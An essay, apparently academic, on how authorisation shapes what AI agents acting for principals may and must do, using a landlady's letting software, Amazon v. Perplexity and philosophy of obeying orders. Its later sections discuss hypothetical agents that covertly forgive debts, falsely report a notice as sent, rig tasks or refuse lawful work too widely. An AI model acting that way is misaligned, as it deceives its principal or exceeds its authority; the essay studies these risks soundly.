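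When the landlady authorises the agent to spend £500, her option to spend the money foolishly stays with her. The agent has discretion only over how to serve her purposes. She can use her option through the agent by telling it to buy the gold taps. Obeying her isn't disloyal, though care may require the agent to mention the price first. If she gave the clerk £500 as a present, the clerk would have the option, but the money would then belong to the clerk, who would no longer be acting as an agent.

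Software complicates loyalty because its supplier has interests of its own. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who asks an AI agent for an item costing less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because its supplier has a deal with that seller. The user got what she asked for within her limit, and may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The law can hold human agents liable for misconduct but not software, so any effective duty of loyalty would have to bind the supplier.

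### Whether an AI agent needs an entitlement of its own

In American law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for a principal and under her control. Riedl and Desai point out that software doesn't agree to anything. The commentary to the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On this view, a landlady whose software serves notices is using a tool, and the software's "power" to serve them means only that its notices count as hers.

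In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to the question of which websites AI agents may use. They argue that an authorised delegate exercises the principal's entitlement rather than asserting its own. They compare the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for an incapacitated patient, since anyone who blocks the relative blocks the patient's own exercise of authority. They conclude that people entitled to use an online service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent.

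One objection is that websites may stop people from lending their accounts to friends, so it seems they may keep out software too. Pattison and colleagues reply that a friend who borrows an account might otherwise have paid for one, whereas an AI agent was never a potential customer. They think the agent is more like a web browser, and that a website shouldn't make access depend on which browser its visitors use.

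This argument shows that the agent needs no entitlement beyond the user's, but not that the user's entitlement includes sending an agent. A dinner invitation entitles you to eat at your friend's house but not to send your cousin, even if your cousin would never have paid for a dinner, because your friend may care who comes. Website owners can similarly have reasons other than lost sales to care how people use their sites.

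Pattison and colleagues accept some of these reasons. Platforms have told them that an agent answering a single question may create twenty times as much traffic as a person would. They would let platforms restrict agents to prevent overload, fraud or harm to other people's privacy, and in exceptional cases to keep a support group for humans only. A restriction would have to be the mildest one that serves its purpose, and its drawbacks could not outweigh its benefits. Protecting a platform's market position wouldn't count as a good reason, and protecting its advertising revenue might not either. Agents would have to identify themselves as authorised.

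These proposals limit what platforms may demand, and they need a separate defence. Whether platforms should have a duty to admit agents is a question of justice and policy, like the one Hohfeld raised about *Quinn v. Leathem*.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated proxy use privileges she already has. She must be able to revoke the delegation, and the proxy must act as her representative and stay within her permissions. The right concerns only how she uses her account. It gives the company that supplies the proxy no independent right of entry, and it doesn't allow anyone to defeat security checks or collect other people's data beyond the authorised task. In Hohfeld's terms, the right would give her an immunity, since the platform could no longer end her privilege merely because she exercises it through an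 automated proxy.

Zhang and Xu use an economic model to compare three ways of allocating control. If platforms decide, users and developers invest too little in agents, because a platform can shut them out after they have done the work. If users decide, developers invest too little in safety, because other people bear part of the harm. The third system, certification, protects agents that meet verifiable standards and lets platforms exclude the rest. Zhang and Xu show that certification can do better than the other two, but their simulations use illustrative numbers and don't estimate the effects on any real platform. They also expect platform control to work better where privacy or harm to third parties matters most.

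### Being allowed and being able

An agent can have permission to act without the practical ability to do so, or the ability without the permission. Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026) show this in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* with a simplified model of a sale. An owner leaves goods with a broker and gives him the power to sell them. The broker has this power from the start, but until the owner instructs him to sell, he has no duty to do so and, in the model, no practical ability either.

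If the broker goes bankrupt after receiving the instruction, he loses the power to sell, but he still has the goods and can hand them to a buyer. If a creditor seizes the goods, he still has a duty to sell them even though he no longer has them. And if he sells the goods, he keeps his power to sell them until someone ends it. Marino and colleagues argue that designers of AI systems should look for such mismatches in advance. An agent that can do more than it is permitted to do is hard to control, while one that has a duty but lacks the necessary tools will fail at its task.

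In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Dias Ferreira (2026) draws a related distinction between the authority to act for a principal and control over whether the agent runs at all. A customer may grant the authority while a software company has the control. If the customer withdraws her authorisation, the agent may no longer act for her, but it keeps running until someone who can stop it does.

Suppose the landlady tells her letting software to stop serving notices but forgets to change the password to her mailbox. The software can still send a notice, though it no longer has permission to. Some tenants might be entitled to treat the notice as hers, because she had told them to expect notices from the software and never told them otherwise. To end the arrangement properly, she has to withdraw the permission, cut off the access and tell the tenants.

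### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been litigating over an agent that has the user's permission but not the website's. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity had ignored repeated requests to stop. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law.

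On 9 March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (a temporary order that lasts while a case continues) against Perplexity. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge thought Amazon was likely to win because Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access, regardless of what its customers had permitted. This fits the general rule that a person can't waive a third party's claims. A customer who lets an agent into her account waives her own claim against its entry, but not Amazon's claims over its computers.

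The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August, holding that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. It didn't hold that a customer's permission overrides Amazon's refusal. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon, so the court treated the user as the person who accesses Amazon. The assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals.

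The court limited its decision to these statutes and facts. McCarthy reports that the court left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, and noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. If the customer is the one who accesses Amazon, the relevant terms are the ones she agreed to when she opened her account. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's analysis, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users themselves. He sees no easy answer, because websites need a way to keep out hostile traffic, but people can't be expected to research whether they have permission to visit every site they use.

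Amazon has since relied more on its contracts. On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected its latest request to keep Perplexity out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint eleven days later, Constantin reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). It had also just blocked Meta's assistant, Muse. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at Muse's launch that it can't see passwords.

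The block makes shopping through Muse impossible whether or not the customer is allowed to do it. Amazon is like Hohfeld's salad owner who keeps hold of the dish. Blocking Muse wrongs nobody unless Amazon's customers have a claim to enter through an agent, which a delegation right would help to give them.

The lawsuit continues. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, a judge dismissed some of the amended claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Because the August decision depended on which computers communicate with Amazon, a version of the assistant that worked differently could lead to a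 different result. The August ruling did not settle whether a user's permission can override a website's refusal.

### The landlady's authorisation, position by position

The landlady has told her agent that it may send reminders and serve notice on tenants in arrears, but must not enter the flats.

| Position | What her authorisation changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | She waives her claim that the agent not read her ledger and files. | The tenant keeps his claim that people stay out of his flat, and any claim he has that his debts stay private. |
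| Privileges | As regards her, the agent may send reminders and notices. | As regards the tenant, the agent has no permission to harass or deceive him. |
| Powers | A notice from the agent can end the tenancy. | Neither she nor the agent can end it when the rent is only one month overdue. |
| Duties | The agent must use its authority with loyalty and care. | The agent has no duty to serve any particular notice. |
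| Liabilities | The tenant can now lose his tenancy through the agent's notice as well as through hers. | He has no duty to leave until someone serves a valid notice and it runs out. |
| Immunities | None. | The tenant can't cancel the agent's authority by objecting to it, but she can withdraw it. |

If the agent is a clerk, the clerk has the duties in the table. If it is software, a tenant who receives an abusive letter can't recover anything from it. The landlady will therefore want a contract that makes the supplier responsible for the software's failures, though she should expect to be responsible for many of them herself.

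The table also shows that the agent would need permission from three parties to help the tenant in hospital by filing his grant application on the council's website. The landlady can allow it to spend time on this, but only the tenant can authorise an application in his name, and only the council can decide whether its website accepts applications from software.

Suppose she now writes, "Serve notice on every tenant in arrears by Friday." This adds a mandate, so the agent now owes her a duty to serve the notices and no longer has the privilege, with respect to her, of holding one back. The instruction doesn't change the tenant's claims or the facts about his illness that made the agent hesitate.

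## Whether authorisation settles what the agent ought to do

The landlady's instruction to serve every notice by Friday gives her agent a duty to her. But other considerations can outweigh a duty to one person, so it is a further question whether the agent ought, all things considered, to serve the notice on the tenant in hospital. Someone who says that her authorisation settles this might mean any of three things:

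- The permission thesis: if the principal has authorised an act, the agent may perform it.
- The duty thesis: if the principal has instructed the agent to perform an act, the agent ought to perform it.
- The responsibility thesis: the principal is responsible for the act, and the agent is not.

A person can accept one of these and reject another. A surgeon is permitted to operate because her patient has asked her to, but she is still responsible for the operation. A courier who unknowingly delivers chocolates that the sender has poisoned does something he ought not to do, but the sender is to blame. Responsibility also has several parts. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses a soldier, Jose, who obeys an order without knowing the facts that make it morally impermissible. Kutz asks separately whether Jose was rationally justified in obeying, whether he was obliged to obey, whether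 he is culpable, and whether a court could legitimately punish him.

### Owning another person's act

Thomas Hobbes defended all three theses. Pattison and colleagues cite him, among other philosophers, when they argue that an AI agent needs no entitlement beyond its user's. In "Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated", a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes compares a representative to an actor on a stage. He calls the person who "owns" the representative's words and deeds their author. Authority is the right to do an act, and a representative acts by authority when the person whose right it is has commissioned or licensed him. A covenant the representative makes binds the author as if the author had made it himself, but only if it falls within the commission.

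Hobbes then considers an author who commands something against the law of nature, meaning the rules that reason teaches people for living together in peace. If the representative has already covenanted to obey, then "not he but the author breaketh the law of Nature", because the act does not count as the representative's. Refusing would be his own act, however, and it would break the law of nature that forbids breach of covenant. So a clerk who has promised to follow the landlady's instructions both may and ought to serve the notice, and if serving it is wrong, the landlady is the one who does wrong.

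This argument depends on the earlier promise, so it is hard to apply to software, which makes no promises. On Hobbes's account, the landlady might still own what her software does, because she authorised it. But he gives no reason to think the software ought to obey.

Hobbes also overstates what a promise to obey can do. *Promises and Following Orders* (2013), a blog post, argues that swearing to obey doesn't excuse soldiers and police officers who enforce unjust laws, and *Leviathan*'s representative is in much the same position. A promise gives away some of the promiser's own freedom, so the clerk's promise to obey can't remove the tenant's claims, which the landlady can't waive either. If the clerk had promised to do whatever a gangster asked, and he told her to burn down a flat, hardly anyone would think that she ought to keep her promise or that he alone was responsible for the arson.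 A promise to obey does matter when an order is only mildly wrong, or when it is unclear whether the order is wrong, but that is a much weaker claim than Hobbes's.

### Deferring to someone better placed to decide

Joseph Raz explained how an instruction could deserve obedience without relying on a promise. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that a directive from a legitimate authority replaces some of the other reasons for or against an action, instead of being one more reason to weigh against them. Suppose two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, who weighs the reasons on each side and decides. If the two people then weighed the same reasons again, along with her decision, they would count those reasons twice, and going to her would have been pointless. Her decision gives them an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on their own weighing.

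Raz attached conditions to this. An authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. The normal way to justify its authority is to show that these people will act better on those reasons by following its directives than by judging each case for themselves. He later added that deciding the matter correctly must be more important than deciding it for oneself. Authority can therefore vary by person and subject. Raz thought an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to a government's authority on drug safety, even if most other people were.

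The landlady meets these conditions on some subjects. She knows whether she can afford to wait for the rent and how often this tenant has broken his word, so her agent will probably serve her interests better by following her instructions than by guessing. She is much less clearly the better judge of what she owes to a sick tenant, since she has money at stake. Her instruction also replaces only the reasons it was meant to reflect, and if she wrote it before he fell ill, it was probably not meant to reflect his illness.

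Within these limits, Raz's account supports the permission thesis and the duty thesis, but not the responsibility thesis. An agent that defers has to judge whether the person instructing it has authority on the subject, and it can be responsible for judging badly.

Raz also distinguished great mistakes from clear ones. Suppose someone adds up thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number. The error may be tiny, but anyone can see it at a glance. A different error might put the total out by thousands, yet nobody could tell without redoing the sum. Raz left open whether clearly mistaken directives are binding. But his example shows that an agent could refuse to act on clear mistakes without reopening every decision. If the tenant's rent has arrived and somebody has credited it to the flat next door, the software can detect that he isn't in arrears without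 judging whether landladies should evict sick tenants.

### Mistaken orders from a fair procedure

David Estlund argues in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007) that an agent who correctly judges an order to be unjust may still have a duty to obey it. He starts with a jailer called Jason, who has watched a convict's trial on television and can see that the man is innocent. The court followed fair rules and the jurors did their honest best, but they were fooled. Jason could let the man escape his twenty-year sentence, and nobody would know it was deliberate. Estlund thinks Jason is permitted, and also obligated, to keep him locked up.

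Readers who disagree can consider a man who is guilty of embezzling $1,000 and has been sentenced to twenty years, when any sentence above five would be morally indefensible. If jailers ought to act on their own view of what is just, Jason should let the man escape after five years, but most people would hesitate to tell Jason to do that.

The order binds Jason because of how the court reached it. Estlund imagines replacing the trial with a vote in which citizens choose whether to imprison someone for any reason they like, such as a business rivalry or a family feud. The vote could be fair, and the defendant could take part, but nobody would be trying to find out whether he was guilty. Jason could no longer say that someone else had taken responsibility for determining guilt. Estlund therefore proposes an "honest mistake" standard, under which an unjust order can bind if it comes from a legitimate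 process that makes a competent, though fallible, effort to inflict the harm only when it is just.

Estlund also limits how badly the authority may err. An order doesn't bind if the act would be far from just even on the authority's view of the facts, or if that view is far from reasonable. Soldiers ordered to give prisoners two meals a day when justice requires three should probably obey, after protesting if they can, but soldiers ordered to torture prisoners should not. Estlund accepts some uncomfortable results. If the American political process met his standard in 2003, as he assumes for the sake of argument, a soldier who had good reason to believe that Iraq was no threat still had a duty to fight, provided the government's contrary view was not too unreasonable.

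When all the conditions hold, Estlund accepts the permission thesis, the duty thesis and part of the responsibility thesis. In *The Weight of Authority in War*, Estlund (2025) says that an unjust killing can wrong the person killed without being a wrong by the soldier who carries it out. But soldiers remain responsible for judging whether their government is attending to the question of justice at all. He thinks at least some German soldiers in the Second World War failed in this judgment, because they knew or should have known that Hitler's aggression had no justification. Lefkowitz (2010), in *Legitimate Authority, Following Orders, and Wars of Questionable Justice*, argues that Estlund's theory leaves individuals room to assess the justice of the wars they fight.

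The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks some acts are too seriously wrong for even a just institution to demand. His clearest example is executing someone you know to be innocent. Estlund replies that anyone who excuses the executioner from obeying must either excuse the jailer too or explain why killing an innocent person is different from jailing one. One explanation is that a court can release a prisoner when it discovers its mistake. Estlund excludes this by stipulating that nobody will ever clear the prisoner's name. But real jailers can hardly ever know that, so in practice they have a reason to obey that executioners lack.

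Another objection to Estlund's theory, made in *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism* (2023), is that it doesn't adequately separate the seriously wrong orders that bind from those that don't. Estlund admits that "not even close" is vague. The legal philosopher David Luban pointed out to him that the German jurist Gustav Radbruch had drawn a similar line after the Second World War. Radbruch thought judges should apply unjust statutes unless the injustice became unbearable. Yet he exonerated executioners who had carried out unjust sentences, so he evidently thought responsibility depends on a person's role in the legal process.

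Massimo Renzo argues in *Political Authority and Unjust Wars* (2018) that an order from a legitimate state acting in good faith creates an obligation to fight, which gives way if the soldier has inquired properly and is justifiably confident enough that the war is unjust. Estlund objects that severity matters too. It would be absurd, he argues, to require a soldier to help bring about the collapse of civilisation merely because he was not quite sure enough that the war was unjust. Estlund doesn't conclude that soldiers must refuse every order to kill in an unjust war. In his view, a country defending its survival may sometimes kill attacking conscripts who are neither to blame nor dangerous themselves, so considerations other than death and injury can help to justify killing.

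The landlady's decision looks very different from a trial, because she is a party to the dispute and nothing in the way she decides gives the tenant's interests an independent hearing. The process around her protects him better. The legislature that required two months' arrears may have thought about tenants who fall ill, and in many places a landlady also needs a court order to remove a tenant who stays after the notice expires. Estlund's argument therefore gives her agent a reason to defer to that process more than to her. One of the conditions in his 2025 article is that the authority has considered whatever relevant evidence the subordinate has. She may not meet it, because the software has read about the hospital and she may not have.

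### Lawful help with immoral ends

Lawyers often know their clients' aims and help anyway. In 1975, the philosopher Richard Wasserstrom imagined a client who wants to disinherit her children because they opposed the war in Vietnam. Her lawyer might think this is a terrible reason, but the legal scholar Stephen Pepper argues in *The Lawyer's Amoral Ethical Role* (1986) that the lawyer does well to draft the will.

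Pepper starts from the idea that law is a public good. It allows people to make wills, form companies and enforce contracts, and so to run their own lives. This autonomy is morally valuable, and in a complicated legal system people often can't exercise it without a lawyer. A lawyer who helps only with projects she approves of makes her client's access to the law depend on her conscience. Pepper warned that if all lawyers did this, an oligarchy of lawyers would rule. He also quotes Albert Alschuler's related worry that clients would have judges instead of lawyers if lawyers were as loyal to their opponents and the public as to their clients.

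This is a strong defence of the permission thesis for lawful acts. It supports the duty thesis less, because Pepper lets lawyers choose their clients and encourages them to discuss the morality of a plan with the client before carrying it out. The responsibility thesis often accompanies this view. Warner (2021) describes the lawyer as an "amoral technician" who doesn't endorse her client's actions and so shouldn't have to answer for them morally, and notes that this is a convenient way out for lawyers working on the edge of the law. Pepper's argument doesn't need the responsibility thesis, because if helping people use the law is good, a lawyer can take responsibility for helping.

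Pepper's lawyer stops at the limits of the law, but Pepper himself saw a serious problem with this. American law schools teach students to treat law largely as a prediction of what courts and officials will do, and on that view a fine looks like a price. If the law forbids the landlady to cut off a tenant's heating, but the fine is small and inspectors never come, an adviser who thinks only about consequences for the client might not treat the ban as a limit.

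In *The Lysistratian Prerogative* (1986), Luban replied to Pepper that it can be good for people to make their own choices even when what they choose is bad. It may be good that you decide for yourself whether to lie, but your lie is still bad, and so is helping you tell it. The title refers to the Greek comedy in which Lysistrata persuades the women of Greece to refuse their husbands sex until the men end a war. Luban thinks lawyers may likewise withhold their services from projects they think wrong. Other people's reluctance to help has always been an informal obstacle to bad schemes, and many people drop such schemes without serious thought because they expect nobody to help. He therefore rejects the permission thesis for immoral acts, even lawful ones, and so rejects the duty thesis too.

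Luban's distinction shows that the value of letting people choose doesn't by itself make it good to help them do what they choose. But it doesn't resolve Pepper's worry about what happens when everyone refuses. If one lawyer declines to write the will, the client can go to another, but if they all decline, she loses a legal right because of lawyers' private opinions. The problem is more serious when there are few lawyers or when they think alike.

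Acting for others carries a further danger. Pepper quotes the lawyer Charles Curtis, who observed in 1951 that a lawyer may act for a client on a lower standard than either of them would accept when acting alone. This could easily happen at the letting office. The landlady might hesitate if she had to write the hospital ward on the envelope herself, and so might the clerk if it were her own flat. But if the landlady assumes that the clerk will mention any difficulty, and the clerk assumes that the landlady has thought of everything, neither hesitates and the notice goes out.

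### What renaming an act leaves unchanged

The political philosopher Arthur Applbaum attacked a different defence of professional roles in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999). People in these roles often describe their actions in terms that only the role makes available. A lawyer who leads a jury to believe something she thinks false says that she is advocating, not deceiving. Applbaum replies that the ordinary description still applies, so an act can be both advocacy and deception, just as a boxer who scores a point has also hit a man in the face.

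His best-known case is Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who beheaded people for successive regimes around the time of the French Revolution. Sanson maintained that it was the government's place to decide who should die. But if he killed people who had done nothing to deserve it, he still killed them, even if the act was called an execution, and their complaint was partly against him. Renaming an act can't establish the permission thesis or shift responsibility away from the person who does it.

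Applbaum's point shows only that Sanson needed a justification that addressed the killing, not that he acted wrongly. The boxer has such a justification, because his opponent agreed to the fight. Estlund agrees that Sanson had none, since many of the people he killed were condemned for blatantly political reasons. But Estlund thinks Jason the jailer has one, even though "locking up an innocent man" is still a true description of what Jason does. So the fact that such descriptions remain true rules out a bad defence of obedience, but not Estlund's. When the landlady's agent is "processing the arrears list", it is also "telling a man in hospital to leave his home", and any justification for serving the notice has to cover both descriptions.

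### Superior orders in international law

In 1950, the United Nations' International Law Commission formulated the principles behind the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders. Under Principle IV, an order from a government or a superior doesn't relieve a person of responsibility under international law, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". The principle rules out the defence that someone was only following orders, unless that person had no moral choice, such as a conscript whose officer would have shot him for refusing. It also doesn't prevent a court from reducing the punishment because of the order, which the Nuremberg tribunal's charter had expressly allowed.

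Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, is more lenient in one way. Orders normally provide no defence to a crime that the court can try, but they do if the accused meets all of these conditions:

- she had a legal obligation to obey the government or superior;
- she didn't know that the order was unlawful;
- the order was not manifestly unlawful.

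Under the article, every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity is manifestly unlawful, so nobody can use the defence for those crimes. The defence is still available for some war crimes. For example, it might succeed for a soldier who had to obey orders and didn't know that the treaty banned the type of bullet she was issued, if the ban was not obvious.

Neither text supports the permission thesis. A soldier who escapes punishment under Article 33 has still carried out an unlawful order, and the law excuses her without justifying what she did. Under Principle IV, the responsibility thesis fails wherever the subordinate had a moral choice, and under Article 33 it holds only within narrow limits. International criminal law also holds superiors responsible for the crimes they order. A superior and a subordinate can therefore both be fully responsible for the same crime, since the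 responsibility of one needn't reduce that of the other.

These rules concern people who commit international crimes, so they don't apply directly to a clerk who serves a lawful notice, or to software. But they show that even armies, which depend on obedience more than letting offices do, can't treat an order as settling what a subordinate may do.

### Whether machines should defer

An obvious reason for AI agents to defer is that they make mistakes. Riedl and Desai mention an airline's chatbot that authorised a lower fare than the company's policy allowed, and a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43. They also report the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's hypothetical in which someone asks an agent how to avoid a boring class and it phones in a bomb threat. An agent that can misread a request this badly can also be wrong about what morality requires.

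A model's moral mistakes would also spread further than a clerk's, because the same model may work for thousands of landlords. People can also exploit its principles. If tenants learn that the software never sends notices to hospital patients, some will falsely claim to be patients. An agent that leaves decisions to people gives them a chance to notice and correct such problems.

This argument would weaken if machines became better judges than the people they work for, because on Raz's account an agent has less reason to defer to its principal on subjects it judges better than she does. But Estlund gives a reason to defer that doesn't depend on who is more accurate. A particular jailer might be more reliable than the courts, but other people usually can't be expected to accept that he is. Similarly, even if software is right about evictions more often than its owner, she and the tenant may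 have no good way to check this, and neither of them chose it as a judge.

#### The check that obedient machines remove

A government that wants to lock up its opponents has traditionally needed clerks to draw up lists, police to make arrests and jailers to hold the prisoners. Any of them may refuse, resign or tell a journalist. Software that obeyed every order would let the government do without them. Fear of prison may also stop a person from committing a crime when her conscience doesn't, but software can't be imprisoned.

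Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues make this worry central in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They imagine AI "henchmen" that would be completely loyal to a criminal and have none of a human accomplice's fear or scruples. They propose that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should rigorously obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Such agents would be loyal to their principals but would refuse to break those laws for them. Legislatures would impose legal duties directly on the agents, without having to give them all the rights of a person. They think this has become practical because current models can read and reason about laws written in ordinary language, so programmers needn't translate each law into code.

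The proposal denies both the permission thesis and the duty thesis for illegal acts. A major advantage is that public law sets these limits. A clerk who refuses an order because obeying it would be a crime isn't imposing her private morality, so Pepper's worry about an oligarchy doesn't arise.

The proposal has gaps, though. A government may change the law before it arrests its opponents, and an agent that only follows the law would then help with the arrests. Pepper's problem also applies, because an agent trained to predict enforcement might treat an unenforced ban as permission. A determined wrongdoer could also avoid agents with these limits. Riedl and Desai expect models with safety training to often refuse malicious requests, but they note that malicious users can turn to models without that training. The proposal also doesn't help with the landlady's notice, which is lawful.

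#### Refusing on moral grounds

A designer might fill these gaps by letting agents refuse lawful orders that they judge immoral. This is risky because subordinates who act on conscience can obstruct just decisions as well as unjust ones. In 2015, for example, after the Supreme Court recognised same-sex couples' right to marry, a Kentucky county clerk refused on religious grounds to issue marriage licences. Luban's informal obstacles can likewise stop good projects.

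The risk is greater with software because a few companies supply the most capable models. A client whose lawyer declines to write a will can ask thousands of others. But if most letting offices used the same model and it refused to serve notice on anyone who was ill, its supplier would in effect have changed tenancy law in those cities without a vote. So a widely used agent should have narrower grounds for moral refusal than a single clerk. Confidence and severity, the two considerations in the dispute between Renzo and Estlund, suggest that the agent should refuse a lawful order only if the wrong would be grave and it has very good reason to think the act is wrong.

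### Declining and acting unasked

Suppose the software decides that serving the notice would be cruel. It could tell the landlady that it won't send the notice, mark the arrears as paid, or write to the tenant's sister behind the landlady's back. The same moral judgement might prompt any of these, but declining is easier to justify than taking an unauthorised step.

One reason is that declining doesn't use anything that belongs to the principal. Declining breaches the duty that the landlady's instruction created, but she keeps every power she had before. Marking the debt as paid would purport to use her power to forgive it, a power she never gave the agent.

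Declining is also easier to correct than intervening. If the agent openly refuses, she can argue with it, use another agent or post the notice herself. If it secretly forgives the debt, she may not find out for months, and by then the tenant may have spent the money on something else. There are also many ways to intervene on someone's behalf, and an agent that will take unauthorised steps in an emergency can be manipulated by anyone who can convince it that there is one.

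Estlund gives less weight to the difference between declining to carry out an order and interfering with it. Many people think that Jason should resign rather than let the convict escape, because his replacement will carry out the sentence anyway. Estlund replies that they have already conceded that the court's decision should stand. If every replacement may resign too, nobody has to carry out the sentence. He accepts that jailers may resign with due notice but doubts that they may quit on the spot to avoid a particular order.

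His reply is stronger against software than against clerks. When one clerk declines, the landlady can ask another, but every copy of the same model may decline for the same reason. She can still post a letter herself. If only the software can operate a hospital's records, the hospital may have no such alternative, and the software's refusal would then work as a veto.

The asymmetry also holds only for open refusals. In another of Estlund's examples, Elizabeth, an executioner in Texas, could rig the switch so that it fails. She would then be pretending to carry out the order, which stops anyone else from doing it, rather than declining. Software that deliberately sent the notice to the wrong address, or reported it as sent when it wasn't, would do the same. Refusing halfway through a task can also cause harm. If the agent cancels the building's insurance and then refuses to buy the new policy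 because it objects to the insurer, the flats have no cover, so it should raise its objection before it starts.

Sometimes, though, inaction is clearly the worse wrong. In the American case of *Spaulding v. Zimmerman* (1962), lawyers defending a personal injury claim learned from a doctor's report that the plaintiff had an aneurysm that might kill him. He didn't know about it, and they didn't tell him. In *The Lysistratian Prerogative*, Luban contrasts this with a case in which lawyers kept secret where their client had hidden his victims' bodies. Luban sees a strong reason for keeping that secret but none for keeping the aneurysm secret. The victims were already dead, whereas a warning might have saved the plaintiff.

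The landlady's software could face a similar choice if a sensor showed carbon monoxide in a flat. It should warn whoever is there, even if its instructions cover only rent. The landlady would almost certainly want it to, so it could probably treat this as implied authority. Even if she had forbidden it to contact anyone about the boiler, it should still send the warning, because a life is at stake, the evidence is good, there may be no time to consult anybody, and a warning does little damage if the sensor is faulty. Very few of an agent's possible moral reasons for exceeding its authority meet all these conditions.

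### The notice to the hospital

By Wednesday, the software has found the tenant's hospital letter in his file. The landlady didn't mention illness in her instruction. The software should ask her whether she still wants the notice to go out.

The case for asking the landlord doesn't depend on the software's view that serving the notice is wrong. American agency law already requires agents to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts they have reason to know the principal would want. A useful message would say that the tenant is in hospital, that a council grant might cover the arrears, and that the notice will be ready on Friday if the landlord wants it. Once she has read it, her decision comes closer to meeting Estlund's condition that the authority knows what its subordinate knows. If the software asked about everything, she would soon approve messages without reading them, but this question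 is worth asking because the tenant's stay in hospital could easily change her mind.

Suppose the landlord replies that she knows the tenant is ill, that he ignored three offers to pay in instalments before he fell ill, and that she can't pay her mortgage. Many people would still call the notice harsh, but it is lawful and she has considered the facts, so serving it isn't a grave and clear enough wrong to justify refusal. The software should serve it. A clerk might reasonably ask a colleague to post it instead. Estlund thinks institutions should make humane provision for jailers who are deeply distressed by an unjust punishment, and a letting office could do the same for its clerks, but software that feels no distress has no claim to this provision.

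She might instead reply that the tenant is unconscious, that nobody is opening his post, and that she wants the notice served now so that it expires before he can object. Even if the law allows this, the agent should refuse to send the notice and tell her so plainly. But refusing doesn't entitle it to cancel the debt or tell her that it sent the notice. If the notice would be unlawful because the rent turns out to be in the neighbour's account, the agent should refuse for that reason alone.

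She might also not reply by Friday. If she had only permitted the agent to serve notice, it could wait. But she instructed it to, so it has to consider what she would lose from a delay. If she would lose a few days' rent, it should hold this notice back, send the others and tell her what it has done. If she would lose the sale of the building, it should serve the notice, because an unanswered question doesn't entitle it to impose a loss that large on her.

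Once the landlady knows about the hospital, she is responsible for deciding whether to end the tenancy. A clerk who also knows and still posts the notice is partly responsible for what happens to the tenant. If the software had read the hospital's letter and never mentioned it, the tenant would also have a complaint against the people who designed it not to report such things.

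## Rules for machines that separate what they may do from what they must do

Designers of such software have to decide in advance when it may act, when it must, and when it should hold back. Roboticists wrote rules of this kind well before people used language models to manage tenancies. Two of their early designs show how easily a machine's rules can leave no room for optional acts.

### A governor for lethal force

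In the late 2000s Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues designed an "ethical governor" for armed military robots. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sat between the part of the robot that proposed actions and the hardware that carried them out. If the robot proposed to use lethal force, the attack went ahead only when all of these conditions held:

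1. Somebody had authorised the robot to use lethal force and had assumed responsibility for it, and there was a military necessity.
2. The robot had identified the target with enough certainty.
3. No active prohibition applied.
4. At least one active obligation to attack applied.
5. Some available weapon and firing position would stop the target without breaching a prohibition or doing damage out of proportion to the military need.

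The prohibitions came from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops on a mission may or must fire. One prohibition ruled out attacks near a cultural landmark. The obligations came only from the rules of engagement.

Lethal force therefore required both an obligation and the absence of a prohibition. Communications of the ACM describes the fourth condition as a check for a "human-generated obligation" to engage the target. If there was none, the robot did not fire and continued its mission.

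Every lethal act by Arkin's robot was either obligatory or forbidden, whereas a soldier may be permitted to fire on an enemy without being required to. This is even stricter than the closed rule, which forbids whatever is not expressly permitted, because express permission alone was not enough to allow a lethal act. The design restricted non-lethal acts much less, since the governor was meant to stop unethical lethal ones.

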